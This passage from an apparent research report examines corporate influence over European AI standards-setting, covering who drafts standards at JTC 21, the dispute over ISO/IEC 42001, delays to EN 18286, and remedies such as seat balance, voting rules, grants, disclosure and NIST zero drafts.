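Many members do little or nothing. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' October 2024 member list, officials had written "No further response" beside two of the first four names. The August list included an engineer from the IT company TCS who later asked to leave the group. In a head count taken that August, he would have counted as much as the editor of a standard.

An anonymous officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and that "people who actually write the standards, it is maximum five". This is one person's estimate and may not hold in other countries or in JTC 21's working groups. JTC 21's leaders have also complained of a shortage of writers. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* lists "People who can write (!)" among the talents the committee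 needed.

If the officer is right, the shares in the tables above are a poor guide to who drafts the standards. Civil society has two of the 89 seats on the British committee, or 2 per cent. If five people did the writing there, civil society's share of the writers could be a fifth or zero, depending on whether one of its two members was among them. Industry has half the seats and could supply all five writers or only one. Writing takes far more time than membership, so an employer's support probably matters more for the five writers than for the 89 members, but no published count covers the writers.

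Treating industry as a single group also assumes that its members want the same thing. The company representatives on JTC 21 came from telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity as well as from large AI vendors, and two worked for DEKRA, which inspects and certifies products. DEKRA might welcome a testing clause that a vendor would want to delete, so even a committee with an industry majority might not vote against the clause.

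Comments on drafts would be more informative than counts of seats. Members sent in more than 1,100 comments on the committee draft of EN 18286 in 2025, according to ETUC, but JTC 21 keeps them confidential.

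## Interviews and drafting histories: what companies won and lost in AI standards

JTC 21 keeps its comment files confidential, so nobody outside the committee can trace a clause from a company's proposal to the adopted text. The best substitute is to compare what companies reportedly wanted, which is known mainly from interviews, with what the standards bodies published.

A French doctoral thesis has the most systematic interviews with members of JTC 21. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed 16 of them between April and October 2024, usually with a second researcher. She had joined the French national body in January 2023 and also attended meetings of JTC 21's Working Group 4. She chose academics, consumer representatives, public officials, and people from small firms and large technology companies. The sample therefore shows the range of opinions but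 not how common each one is.

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people about international standards against bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They chose a mix of people who write standards, people from competing organisations, and people in companies and governments who might use the standards. They asked more about international bodies than about JTC 21.

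Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. As a campaign group, it had a reason to look for abuses, though it also quotes the committee's chair and the Commission. Few people work on these standards, so the three groups of interviewees may overlap, and their reports of the same practice may not be independent.

### The push for ISO/IEC 42001

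The dispute with the clearest outcome was over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited. An expert who took part in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make 42001 the quality management standard for the AI Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, made the milder, more general point that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones.

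A company that sells in many countries would rather comply with one standard than with several. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about 80 per cent of JTC 21's experts also sit on SC 42, and many of them did not want to write the same document twice. An agreement between CEN and ISO also gives an international standard priority unless it can't meet the Commission's request. Nearly 35 per cent of CEN's publications come from ISO, so the supporters of 42001 were asking JTC 21 to do what European committees often do.

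Small firms had less to gain from 42001. One interviewee warned Gornet that management-system standards do not suit small companies and that making 42001 compulsory could put some of them out of business. The same person complained that the standard demands very little. Both can be true, because a firm of ten notices the cost of paperwork that a large firm hardly would, even if the tests recorded in it are undemanding. An expert from a small firm said that small companies generally prefer to be told specifically what to do. The push for 42001 therefore seems to have come from large companies rather than from industry as a whole.

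### Risk to whom?

Experts at JTC 21 objected to ISO and IEC's definition of risk. ISO's management-system standards define it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad for the organisation. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a flaw in a hiring program will cost rejected applicants €100 million. Fixing it would cost the vendor €50 million, while leaving it would cost €5 million in fines and lost customers. If the vendor considers only the risk to itself, it saves €45 million by leaving the flaw. Under the Act's definition, the relevant loss is the applicants' €100 million, and Article 9 requires the vendor to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The expert who sat on both committees said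 that the ISO and IEC definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights".

That criticism is a little too strong, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. But the organisation decides how much weight to give those results, and a company with €45 million at stake is poorly placed to decide that impartially.

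The definition of risk only weakly supports Corporate Europe Observatory's argument that companies set the terms of the European standards by controlling the drafting at SC 42. ISO uses the same definition in management standards for other fields, so the AI companies inherited it. According to the expert from both committees, nobody at SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 considered using it to support a law. The definition may have suited large vendors, but there is no sign that they had to argue for it.

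### What replaced it

JTC 21 agreed to start its own project and go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the AI Act and changing the rest. The European Commission agreed that 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17, partly because of how the standard treats risk. The project produced EN 18286, which the Commission cited in October 2026.

Hallensleben explained the mismatch by saying that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. But the quality management system that Article 17 requires also concerns an organisation. That system is meant to ensure that the provider complies with the Act, whereas 42001 helps an organisation pursue objectives it has largely chosen itself.

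The difference is clearest in testing. One of Gornet's interviewees said that under 42001 an organisation must define its performance requirements, document them, and show that it has met them. The standard does not set the thresholds, and the auditor checks the company against its own target. If one vendor aims for 70 per cent accuracy and reaches 72, while another aims for 95 and reaches 94, only the first has met its target, even though the second sells the more accurate program.

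Article 17 has stricter procedural requirements. It requires tests before, during and after development, and the provider must specify how often to run them. By citing EN 18286, the Commission accepted that the standard covers these duties. But Article 17 does not set a minimum score for the tests either. A quality management standard could satisfy it and still leave the required level of accuracy to the provider, or to the separate standards on accuracy and robustness, which JTC 21 has not finished. The large companies clearly lost the argument over which document would support the law, but they may have lost much less on how well a vendor's program has to perform.

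It is also uncertain whether experts in the committee or the European Commission defeated the supporters of ISO/IEC 42001. The experts opposed the standard, but the Commission agreed with them, and no standard could gain legal effect without its approval. The same experts might have lost a dispute in which the Commission took no position.

### Requirements without thresholds

Companies appear to have had more success in the international committee. The expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements "cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO and IEC standards as recommendations. Hallensleben also said that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

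That preference is harder to satisfy at JTC 21, because only requirements support a presumption of conformity. A vendor that wants this legal protection needs the word "shall" in the text, but it can still try to influence what follows "shall". For example, "The provider shall set and document an accuracy target" is binding but lets the provider choose the number.

Academics, consumer representatives and people in small firms told Gornet that large companies try to keep standards vague. They said company experts claim that the field is too immature for metrics, ask for guidance instead of strict requirements, or file comments to remove important words, including some taken from the AI Act. One interviewee gave examples from published international standards. One standard defines performance as a "measurable result", and another, on data, defines representativeness circularly, by the number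 of representative elements in a dataset.

Companies have a reasonable answer to this. The interviewee who summarised 42001 said it had to stay general because detailed technical rules could tie it to methods that soon become obsolete. People outside industry shared some of these doubts about detailed rules, and one warned that precise but badly designed requirements could ruin companies.

Gornet found that some people from civil society shared industry's preference for general rules, and wanted them combined with more transparency about companies' decisions. The strongest demand for technical detail came from computer scientists, mostly academics. Gornet herself argues against setting thresholds in standards on ethics and fundamental rights. She would prefer separate standards for particular uses of AI, where the context is clear enough to support specific requirements. A missing threshold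 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a company had it removed.

### Measuring fairness

Standards on bias show why a committee might avoid setting a number even without pressure from vendors. Roberts and Ziosi point to ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report that treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy and sets fairness aside.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that the employer's past decisions imply that 60 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. A hiring program that selects those 90 people makes no errors by that measure, but it selects women at half the rate of men. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the rate for the group selected most often may indicate discrimination, so this program would attract suspicion. If the employer used to underrate women, the accuracy test shows only that the program learned to do the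 same.

The four-fifths rule would give a committee a threshold that a laboratory could easily check, but one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard following the rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain under the country's equality law. A single international threshold would have to fit different laws and different ideas of fairness. Another interviewee said that standards bodies have little tradition of settling social questions and concentrate on what counts as proper procedure.

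Roberts and Ziosi also recommend that international bodies concentrate on general procedures and management practices, and leave detailed test methods to organisations that can work faster, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. Their reason is that technology changes quickly and consensus is slow. Large vendors are said to want something similar, but for different reasons.

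The preference for procedures has therefore lasted in some published international standards, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to companies. A case in which company experts got a committee to drop a workable metric would be better evidence. Some of Gornet's interviewees say that companies have blocked technical contributions in this way, but outsiders would need the drafts and comments to check whether the metrics were any good.

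The Commission's final check could affect the European standards still in progress. Under its checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the maker's competence or resources. That should help anyone arguing for a measurable test. However, the Commission also tells reviewers that a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a committee that decides how much difference between men and women is acceptable comes close to doing so. The two criteria may therefore conflict, and for fairness the easiest way to satisfy the second is to leave out a numerical limit.

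Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every prescribed step against bias and still sell a harmful system. Hallensleben acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process, and said this can make outcomes harder to enforce. Gornet warned that the planned "AI trustworthiness framework", a broad standard meant to cover much of the Act, might largely repeat existing legal and ethical principles, which would leave vendors with little more guidance than the Act itself provides.

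### Colleagues from several countries

One of Gornet's interviewees presented a proposal at a meeting, and within ten seconds seven people had raised their hands to object. They came from different countries but worked for the same company and, according to the interviewee, the same team leader. An anonymous expert gave Corporate Europe Observatory a very similar account of people from seven countries who agreed with one another and turned out to have the same line manager. Both accounts may well come from the same witness and describe a single incident.

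Others have seen the practice on a smaller scale. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment from a colleague at the same company who was in another country's delegation. Two more of Gornet's interviewees reported similar behaviour. At the international level, some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described large technology companies placing experts on several national committees to influence more than one country's vote. The interviews are good evidence that companies do this, but they don't show how often.

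Seven colleagues can have more influence than one even if they all make the same argument. They represent one interested party, but a convenor judging consensus who sees seven names from seven countries may conclude that opposition is widespread. The colleagues could also all be right, since people who know the same product may have noticed the same flaw in a proposal.

Influence can also be much less visible. Heads of delegation have to keep to their national position, but an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that "the real influence is in how you say things". A delegate can support a proposal without enthusiasm, or ask a question that encourages others to object. Neither would show up in a comparison of drafts, and listeners may mistake an innocent question for a strategic one.

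Industry participants gave Gornet different accounts of whom they speak for. One said that "when you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying", and described having to keep both employer and country in mind. Others insisted that they speak as experts. Those from the largest technology companies acknowledged that people distrust them but said that standards need their perspective, and some participants from elsewhere agreed. The Commission similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society was clearly better represented than in standards work for other safety laws.

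The side with more people doesn't always get its way. The head of a small firm told Gornet that the balance of power with the big companies changed once the firm had mastered a new subject and others saw that it was in charge of the work. The few civil society participants at JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They all have reasons to describe their own work as effective, but so do the lobbyists who claim to win.

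The companies with the most advanced AI models are not necessarily the most active in writing standards. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several similar companies were largely absent from the international standards bodies. They had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn its procedures, since their products do not need a common standard to function. Several prefer faster organisations that write similar documents.

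### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and a second deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). EN 18286 was approved in June 2026, 14 months after the original deadline. The other standards were still in development when the account was updated on 21 October 2026.

The original timetable was optimistic. It allowed 23 months for a new technology, and legislators did not finish the Act until 2024. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the first request to citation, which was quick compared with the six-year average for harmonised standards found in the Commission's evaluation.

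Even so, some of the delay may have been deliberate. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute over 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling JTC 21 so that the important decisions would stay with the international committee. Gornet's interviewees said a company's expert can stall the work by objecting to a sentence until the group has spent three hours on one paragraph. If enough people give up and leave, nobody will finish the standard.

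The incentives fit this account. One of Gornet's interviewees contrasted AI with telecoms, where a phone that can't call other phones is useless. Most AI products work without a common standard, so their makers lose less from a deadlock. Another interviewee pointed out that large companies can afford to prove compliance another way, while small firms depend on the harmonised standards. A large vendor could therefore hold out longer in the war of attrition described earlier.

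But the dispute over 42001 is a poor example of stalling. Its supporters wanted JTC 21 to adopt the standard unchanged, which could have saved time. The experts who refused also contributed to the delay, and the Commission agreed with them that the text was unsuitable. EN 18286 was still the first of the standards to be finished, despite the lost year, so something else must be holding up the rest.

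A shortage of people is one likely cause. An interviewee told Gornet that there were so many drafts in progress that "there are entire areas where we are totally absent". Another likely cause is the Commission's February 2025 review, which found faults in the existing drafts that the committee then had to correct.

Wider participation may also slow the work, according to some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees. Newcomers who could not attend regularly reopened questions on which a group had almost agreed, or misunderstood the procedure. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants more outsiders on the committees, though outsiders with enough money to attend every meeting would have less need to reopen old questions.

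Simcoe's IETF method could help separate these explanations, because JTC 21 also writes standards that the Commission did not request. If companies are stalling to avoid legal duties, the requested standards should take longer than the others, especially in groups where companies have many experts. A researcher would still have to account for the subject's difficulty and the Commission's closer scrutiny of requested drafts. Interviews alone can't separate the explanations, since an expert who watches a three-hour argument over a paragraph doesn't know whether the objector is stalling or worried about the wording.

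### What the delay changed

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research, the rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring programs, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the first group's deadline moved back 16 months. The duties themselves, including risk management and human oversight, did not change.

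A vendor of hiring software therefore has almost 14 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the date when it must comply with Article 17. That time helps small firms that have to set up a quality management system, but it leaves job applicants worse off, because a vendor that would have had to test its program from August 2026 can wait until December 2027.

Every vendor gains from the postponement, whether or not it helped delay the standards, so the gain doesn't show that anyone delayed the standards on purpose. A company that stalled a working group in 2024 could not have counted on legislators to move the dates. It would also have risked having to comply without a standard to follow.

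The postponement may make stalling more attractive in future. Suppose keeping an expert in a deadlocked committee costs a company €10,000 a month, and each month without the new duties saves it €200,000. If the company expects legislators to wait for the standard, it saves a net €190,000 for every month of deadlock and has no reason to give way. The amended Act sets fixed dates, so companies will gain from delaying the remaining standards only if legislators move those dates again. The European Commission has said it could issue its own guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, which would also reduce what a company can gain by waiting.

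## Attempted remedies and what is known of their effects

People have tried to limit employers' influence over standards since about 1900. Their remedies change who sits on a committee, who votes, who gets money to attend, what participants must disclose, or who writes the draft. Researchers have rarely measured how these changes affected the text of standards, so most of the evidence is about participation.

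### Balancing the seats

A balance rule stops any one interest from dominating a committee. Yates and Murphy, in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, trace it to a debate among engineers over whether people who worked for interested companies should write standards. Some expected such people to serve their employers, while others trusted engineers of high reputation to stay impartial. A more practical group argued that nobody would adopt a voluntary standard unless the makers and buyers of the product had helped to write it. Committees gave companies seats and used the balance rule as a safeguard.

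In an early attempt at balance, the International Association for Testing Materials wanted its committee on iron and steel to have as many buyers and unaffiliated engineers as producers. Its American Section admitted more producers than this balance allowed. When five more producers asked to join, the section admitted them and told the committee to find five engineers from outside manufacturing. In a dispute over steel rails, critics said that steel companies dominated the section at the expense of the railways, which bought the rails, and called its draft specifications "too lenient".

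The committee's American chairman, the consulting engineer William Webster, replied in 1900 that he had brought in steel makers so that they would use the specifications. He added that they came to the meetings, while the other engineers were "too busy to attend". More than a century later, consumer representatives told Galvagna much the same about themselves. A rule about how many seats each group gets can't fix uneven attendance. If a committee has ten producers and ten others, but only nine producers and four others attend, producers make up 69 per cent of those present.

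In 1902 the American Section became independent as the American Society for Testing Materials (ASTM). Under its rules, producers' representatives could never outnumber those of consumers and independent experts combined. The society also elected Charles Dudley as president, a railway chemist who had argued for balance since the section's first meeting. A colleague recalled in 1909 that people had expected a manufacturers' organisation and that both sides came to trust Dudley. According to Yates and Murphy, even a historian who thought the earlier committee favoured the steel makers accepts that the bias ended under Dudley's presidency. But his presidency and the rule began at about the same time, so this history doesn't show what the rule would have achieved without him.

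The railways were also unusual outsiders because they were large companies with their own engineers and enough money at stake to easily justify the price of a seat. The equivalent buyer in AI is a bank that purchases hiring software. A committee of ten vendors and ten banks would satisfy ASTM's rule, but nobody on it would represent the job applicants. The banks might even side with the vendors, since less expensive testing requirements could make the software cheaper.

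ANSI, the American national body, has a stricter rule for committees that write safety standards, usually limiting each interest category to one-third of the seats. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds 54 of JTC 21's 143 seats if consultants count as independents, and 78 if they count as industry. JTC 21 would satisfy a rule like ASTM's only in the first case.

Industry would exceed the one-third limit on either count, unless companies that buy AI formed a separate category. To comply by adding people, JTC 21 would need 19 more from outside industry on the first count, or 91 on the second. At the earlier estimate of €41,500 a year per active expert, this would cost about €790,000 or €3.8 million a year. Removing company experts would cost less, but the committee already lacks people who can write standards.

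JTC 21 has no numerical limit of this kind. The European Commission's request for AI standards obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation" of small firms and civil society. This duty requires only effort, so a committee with any mix of members can fulfil it. The evidence may also come from the organisations under scrutiny, since CEN draws much of its annual report on the EU's standardisation law from an online survey of its own members, the national bodies.

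### Changing who votes

Voting by organisation removes the advantage of sending many participants. A company that pays 20 consultants to join an IEEE project may gain 20 votes if individuals vote, but it has only one if organisations vote. The IEEE switched its 802.20 group to organisational voting after the dispute over undisclosed affiliations. The group's standard was never widely used, so the case is weak evidence on whether the new rule produced a better text.

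Giving each company one vote does not seem to equalise influence. In the American telecoms committees that Dokko and Rosenkopf studied, each company had one vote, yet those that hired well-connected engineers still tended to have more of their patented technology in new projects. A sponsor can also recruit other organisations, as when Microsoft partners joined the Swedish committee and each voted as a separate company. Unaffiliated experts lose their vote under organisational voting unless they can find an organisation to send them.

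The European Union limited companies' voting power at ETSI, the telecoms standards body that they can join directly. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies that represent all interested parties. Under Regulation 2022/2480, adopted that December, only national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, start the necessary projects, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

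Part of the Commission's motive for the reform was to avoid undue influence by actors from other countries in areas such as cybersecurity and hydrogen, according to ActuIA, a trade publication on AI. Under the heading "A lesser role for ETSI", ActuIA also noted that the December 2022 draft request for AI standards went to CEN and CENELEC. Those two bodies already decided by national vote, so the reform changed little for AI.

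Even at ETSI, the law mostly moves the contest over standards to the national bodies rather than ending it. Companies hold half or more of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. A multinational can join several national bodies, though it then has to persuade people in many countries, which takes more work than casting a large block of votes. The law also took these decisions away from all of ETSI's direct members, including universities and small firms, not just the multinationals whose votes had caused the complaint. Company engineers still write most of the proposals on which the national bodies vote.

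EUbusiness reported that the three European standards bodies would also have to adopt principles of good governance and draw on expertise from industry, small firms, civil society and academia. Like the reporting duty in the AI request, this requirement sets no minimum for any of these groups.

### Paying other people to attend

Grants directly address the cost of taking part in standards work. The EU's grants to the four Annex III organisations, which total about €4.2 million a year, rose between 2015 and 2023, and the European Commission says these groups took part in more technical work over that time. It says funding rose because their workload grew as more laws came to rely on harmonised standards. The extra money may well have increased participation, but more requests for standards would have raised both funding and participation.

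The grants also pay for access outside the committees, since the Commission consults these organisations before it issues a request. However, the organisations told the Commission's evaluators that patchy representation in national bodies, which hold the votes, reduces their influence in Europe. Grants to Brussels offices don't give consumer advocates seats on national mirror committees.

In January 2023, JTC 21 set up a task group on inclusiveness, which Small Business Standards and ETUC had proposed. The group meets every month, and civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission also take an active part. The group's main public product is a newsletter on AI standards in Europe and at SC 42, which has about 500 subscribers, according to CEN-CENELEC.

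The newsletter helps outsiders find out which projects exist and whom to contact, which would help with the jargon and confusion that newcomers described to Galvagna. It can't include much about the drafts because, ETUC says, all current projects are confidential. ETUC refers readers to their national bodies for details. After its survey of members, the group also proposed several measures to make the work more inclusive, but it posted them on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where the people they are meant to help can't read them.

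Some civil society groups take part without an Annex III grant. The Commission says active contributors to the AI standards include 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. It has also paid for specific projects to bring in civil society and small firms. These examples count against the prediction that outsiders stay away without a permanent subsidy, though all three groups have funders of some kind.

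Travel funds are a smaller version of the same remedy. For many years the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, ran a fellowship programme that paid for engineers from developing countries to attend meetings. In 2020, Africa and South America still supplied only about 0.5 per cent of RFC authors each. Authorship is a demanding measure of the programme, because the fellowships covered a few trips and writing a standard takes years of work. Even so, the result suggests that airfares are a minor obstacle. The cost estimate for JTC 21 put travel at €4,500 a year and staff time at €36,000.

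AI safety organisations usually rely on philanthropy, so they have sponsors too. One of the field's largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. A foundation has less reason than a vendor to want weak rules, because it doesn't save money when a committee drops a testing clause. But a charity with one main funder has to work on subjects that interest the funder. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks may pay for an expert on frontier models but not for one on software that ranks job applicants.

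Outside money can change which public interests are represented, as well as how many. Public grants have the same weakness, because the EU recognises one organisation each for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. The best test of either kind of funding would compare drafts from groups that had a funded outsider with drafts from similar groups that lost one when a grant ended. JTC 21's confidentiality rules prevent people outside the committee from making this comparison.

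### Naming the sponsor

Disclosure shows who is paying participants but doesn't remove any of them. In a July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory called for the European Commission to adopt rules for standards work like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. According to the Commission, the group wanted a better balance of interests and the disclosure of affiliations, clients and papers.

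The Commission replied in February 2026 that the rules for expert groups would not suit standards work. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. An engineer who works for an AI provider could not honestly do so, so JTC 21 would lose expertise it badly needs. The Commission added that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that decide their own procedures.

This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but the complaint asked mainly for disclosure. A vendor's engineer can state who employs her and keep her seat. The Commission's own 2016 rules for expert groups allow for this. People who serve in a personal capacity must be independent, but companies and other organisations can also join and openly represent an interest. The difficulty in JTC 21 is that CEN-CENELEC treats a vendor's engineer as serving in a personal capacity. If she sat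 as her company's representative, she would not need to declare herself neutral.

The Commission gave a weaker answer on publishing JTC 21's membership and papers, saying that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. CEN-CENELEC's members sell standards, so free drafts might cost them money, but disclosing committee members' employers would not reduce sales, because people don't buy standards for that information.

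In an April 2026 letter on the case, the European Ombudsman asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. The Ombudsman's summary mentions suggestions on how the Commission could encourage more transparency but does not list them.

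The ombudsman suggested only that the Commission encourage other organisations to change, and an ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. Anyone who wants to see JTC 21's affiliations may therefore have to wait for a new law. Supporters of disclosure can still cite the decision, because the ombudsman treated openness as important even where the existing procedure broke no rule.

The IEEE went further after the 802.20 dispute, requiring declarations that made it riskier to conceal a voting bloc, but nobody has published a comparison of how people voted before and after.

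Disclosure could have its largest effect inside the meeting. When seven people from seven countries object to a proposal, a convenor who knows that they share an employer can treat them as one interested party. A list of affiliations on the committee's own platform would be enough for this, and it would avoid most of the data protection and copyright objections to a public register. The list would not reveal a consultant's hidden client, and the convenor would still have to be willing to confront a large company.

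Disclosing who pays a speaker may lead people to dismiss a sound technical point because of its source, and it doesn't help those who can't afford to attend. Its main benefit for research would be better evidence, because if affiliations and comments were public, outsiders could trace a clause from a company's proposal to the adopted text, as they already can at the IETF.

### Officials who check the draft

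Other remedies leave companies in many of the seats but give someone else control over the text. The Commission has this control at the end of the process, when it assesses harmonised standards. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 is the clearest sign that such control can matter, because it kept a text that large companies reportedly wanted from gaining legal force.

The Commission used to rely on outside consultants to check standards, and problems often came to light so late that a finished text had to go back for revision. For AI standards, Commission officials attend meetings throughout the drafting and warn the committee where a draft is likely to fail the check. This should save time, but the officials who judge a draft have spent years advising the committee that wrote it, which may make them reluctant to reject it.

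A reviewer can catch a clause that falls short of the law more easily than one that is weak where the law is vague. If a committee lets the vendor choose its own target for a test, the Commission may have no grounds to object, because Article 17 sets no minimum score. The Commission would also find it hard to reject a standard that arrives close to the legal deadline, because companies would then have no standard to follow.

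Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the rules itself, as common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't comply with the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. It must first consult an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society and academics. Providers that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a harmonised standard.

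The EU used this power in a 2022 regulation that sets common specifications, including numerical levels of performance, for certain high-risk laboratory tests, such as those for HIV. Officials can therefore set the kind of thresholds that AI committees have struggled to agree on. But laboratories largely agree on what counts as a correct HIV result, and experts, courts and governments have no similar agreement on what counts as a fair rate of selection for a job.

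In February 2026 the European Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications under the AI Act, although the standards were already late. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance, and would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment. The power to write specifications may still work as a threat, much as the proposed ban on gas heaters made manufacturers more willing to accept a safety sensor, but the threat is weaker because the Commission is openly reluctant to carry it out. If the Commission did write specifications, it would need technical advice, and much of that would probably come from the companies that now sit on the committee.

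The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that product laws should be specific enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. This would mean that legislators had to settle technical questions that they now leave to committees because they lack the time or knowledge. BEUC wants the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, to check whether a proposed law delegates lawmaking to standards bodies. It would also allow the Commission to require, when it requests a standard, that the drafting take place entirely within the European system, which could have stopped the long argument over adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

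### Someone else writes the first version

In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, started a pilot project on "zero drafts". NIST collects comments from anyone interested in a subject, writes a preliminary standard, and offers it to a private standards body, which then develops it in the usual way. The project's first subjects included how to document AI models and datasets and how to test AI systems.

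NIST's zero drafts make sense given what happens in telecoms, where companies that arrive with a nearly finished text have an advantage over those that only react to it. With a zero draft, publicly paid staff write that text, and a small charity can send NIST one set of comments without sitting through years of meetings. If the draft says that vendors "shall" test each system before release, a company that objects has to persuade the committee to remove the word, which is harder than never proposing it.

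Once a standards body accepts one of NIST's zero drafts, NIST has no control over it, and the committee can remove any of its text. Employers pay for most of the people who make these revisions. Companies also have more staff to answer NIST's requests for comment. NIST answers to a government with its own views on how far to regulate AI, so a change of administration could change what the drafts contain. Because the zero drafts are public, researchers will be able to compare them with the resulting standards, and they could use the deleted clauses to study influence if the standards body also publishes the comments.

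The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI went further and never let companies do the drafting. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They began work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, published three drafts for comment, and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025. That took a little over nine months, compared with about 41 months for EN 18286, from the first request to citation. The comparison favors the Code, which didn't have to specify tests that a laboratory can repeat or go through two rounds of national comments.

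Disputes about access continued even with independent authors. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained that model providers had been given special workshops with the chairs. Most other participants took part through large online meetings and written comments. Article 56 of the AI Act itself gives providers a special role. The AI Office may invite them to take part in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". There is also a practical reason to talk to providers separately, since they know most about how their models work and would have to carry out the commitments.

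The drafts were public, so readers could see what changed and when, but not who caused the changes. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks that providers of the most capable models should assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. Civil society groups objected to the change, which was the kind of weakening they feared from the companies' access. But the chairs may have decided that discrimination fitted badly in a chapter on catastrophic harm, or that other laws deal with it better.

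Companies also had influence that didn't depend on access, because the Code is voluntary and its drafters needed the largest developers to sign. Most of them did, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Lerner and Tirole described the same need for adopters, but in their model it restrains sponsors, because sceptical users demand a better standard. Here the users are the regulated companies, so the need for adopters would have pushed the drafters towards commitments that those companies could accept.

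### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

The Commission now wants to replace the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, in large part to speed up standard-setting. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* explains that the Commission ranks slow standards among the "Terrible Ten" barriers in the single market. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the new rules are supposed to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

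A shorter process would help outsiders if the monthly workload stayed the same. At the rates used earlier, following one standard costs about €8,300 a year, so a charity would pay €33,200 over four years instead of €49,800 over six. If committees instead fit six years of meetings into four, the total hours stay the same but the monthly workload rises by half. That schedule would suit a company with several specialists better than a union official who can spare an afternoon a week.

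The proposal has three parts that bear on who writes standards:

- European and national standards bodies would have stronger obligations to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities can take part, and new duties of transparency and accountability.
- Other standards organisations could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised, and the Commission could make wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions.
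- The law would clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications.

It would also put standards developed under EU law in free online repositories, in line with the Court's 2024 ruling. Small firms and charities would then not have to pay for the finished text. Free drafts would be more useful to people who want to change a standard, because its content is already settled by the time it reaches a repository.

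Letting in other organisations could have the largest effect on sponsors. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. Many programmers who have never joined a national standards body already write software in public, and their projects keep records of who changed what. Much of the work relevant to AI agents takes place in such projects.

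The newcomers may also include industry consortia. If they can supply texts with legal effect, companies will have more reason to engage in forum shopping, which has so far offered them little under the AI Act. A consortium with high fees and no consumer members could produce an urgent specification quickly, partly because no member would object. The effect of admitting newcomers therefore depends largely on whether the duties on participation and transparency apply to them as strictly as to CEN and CENELEC.

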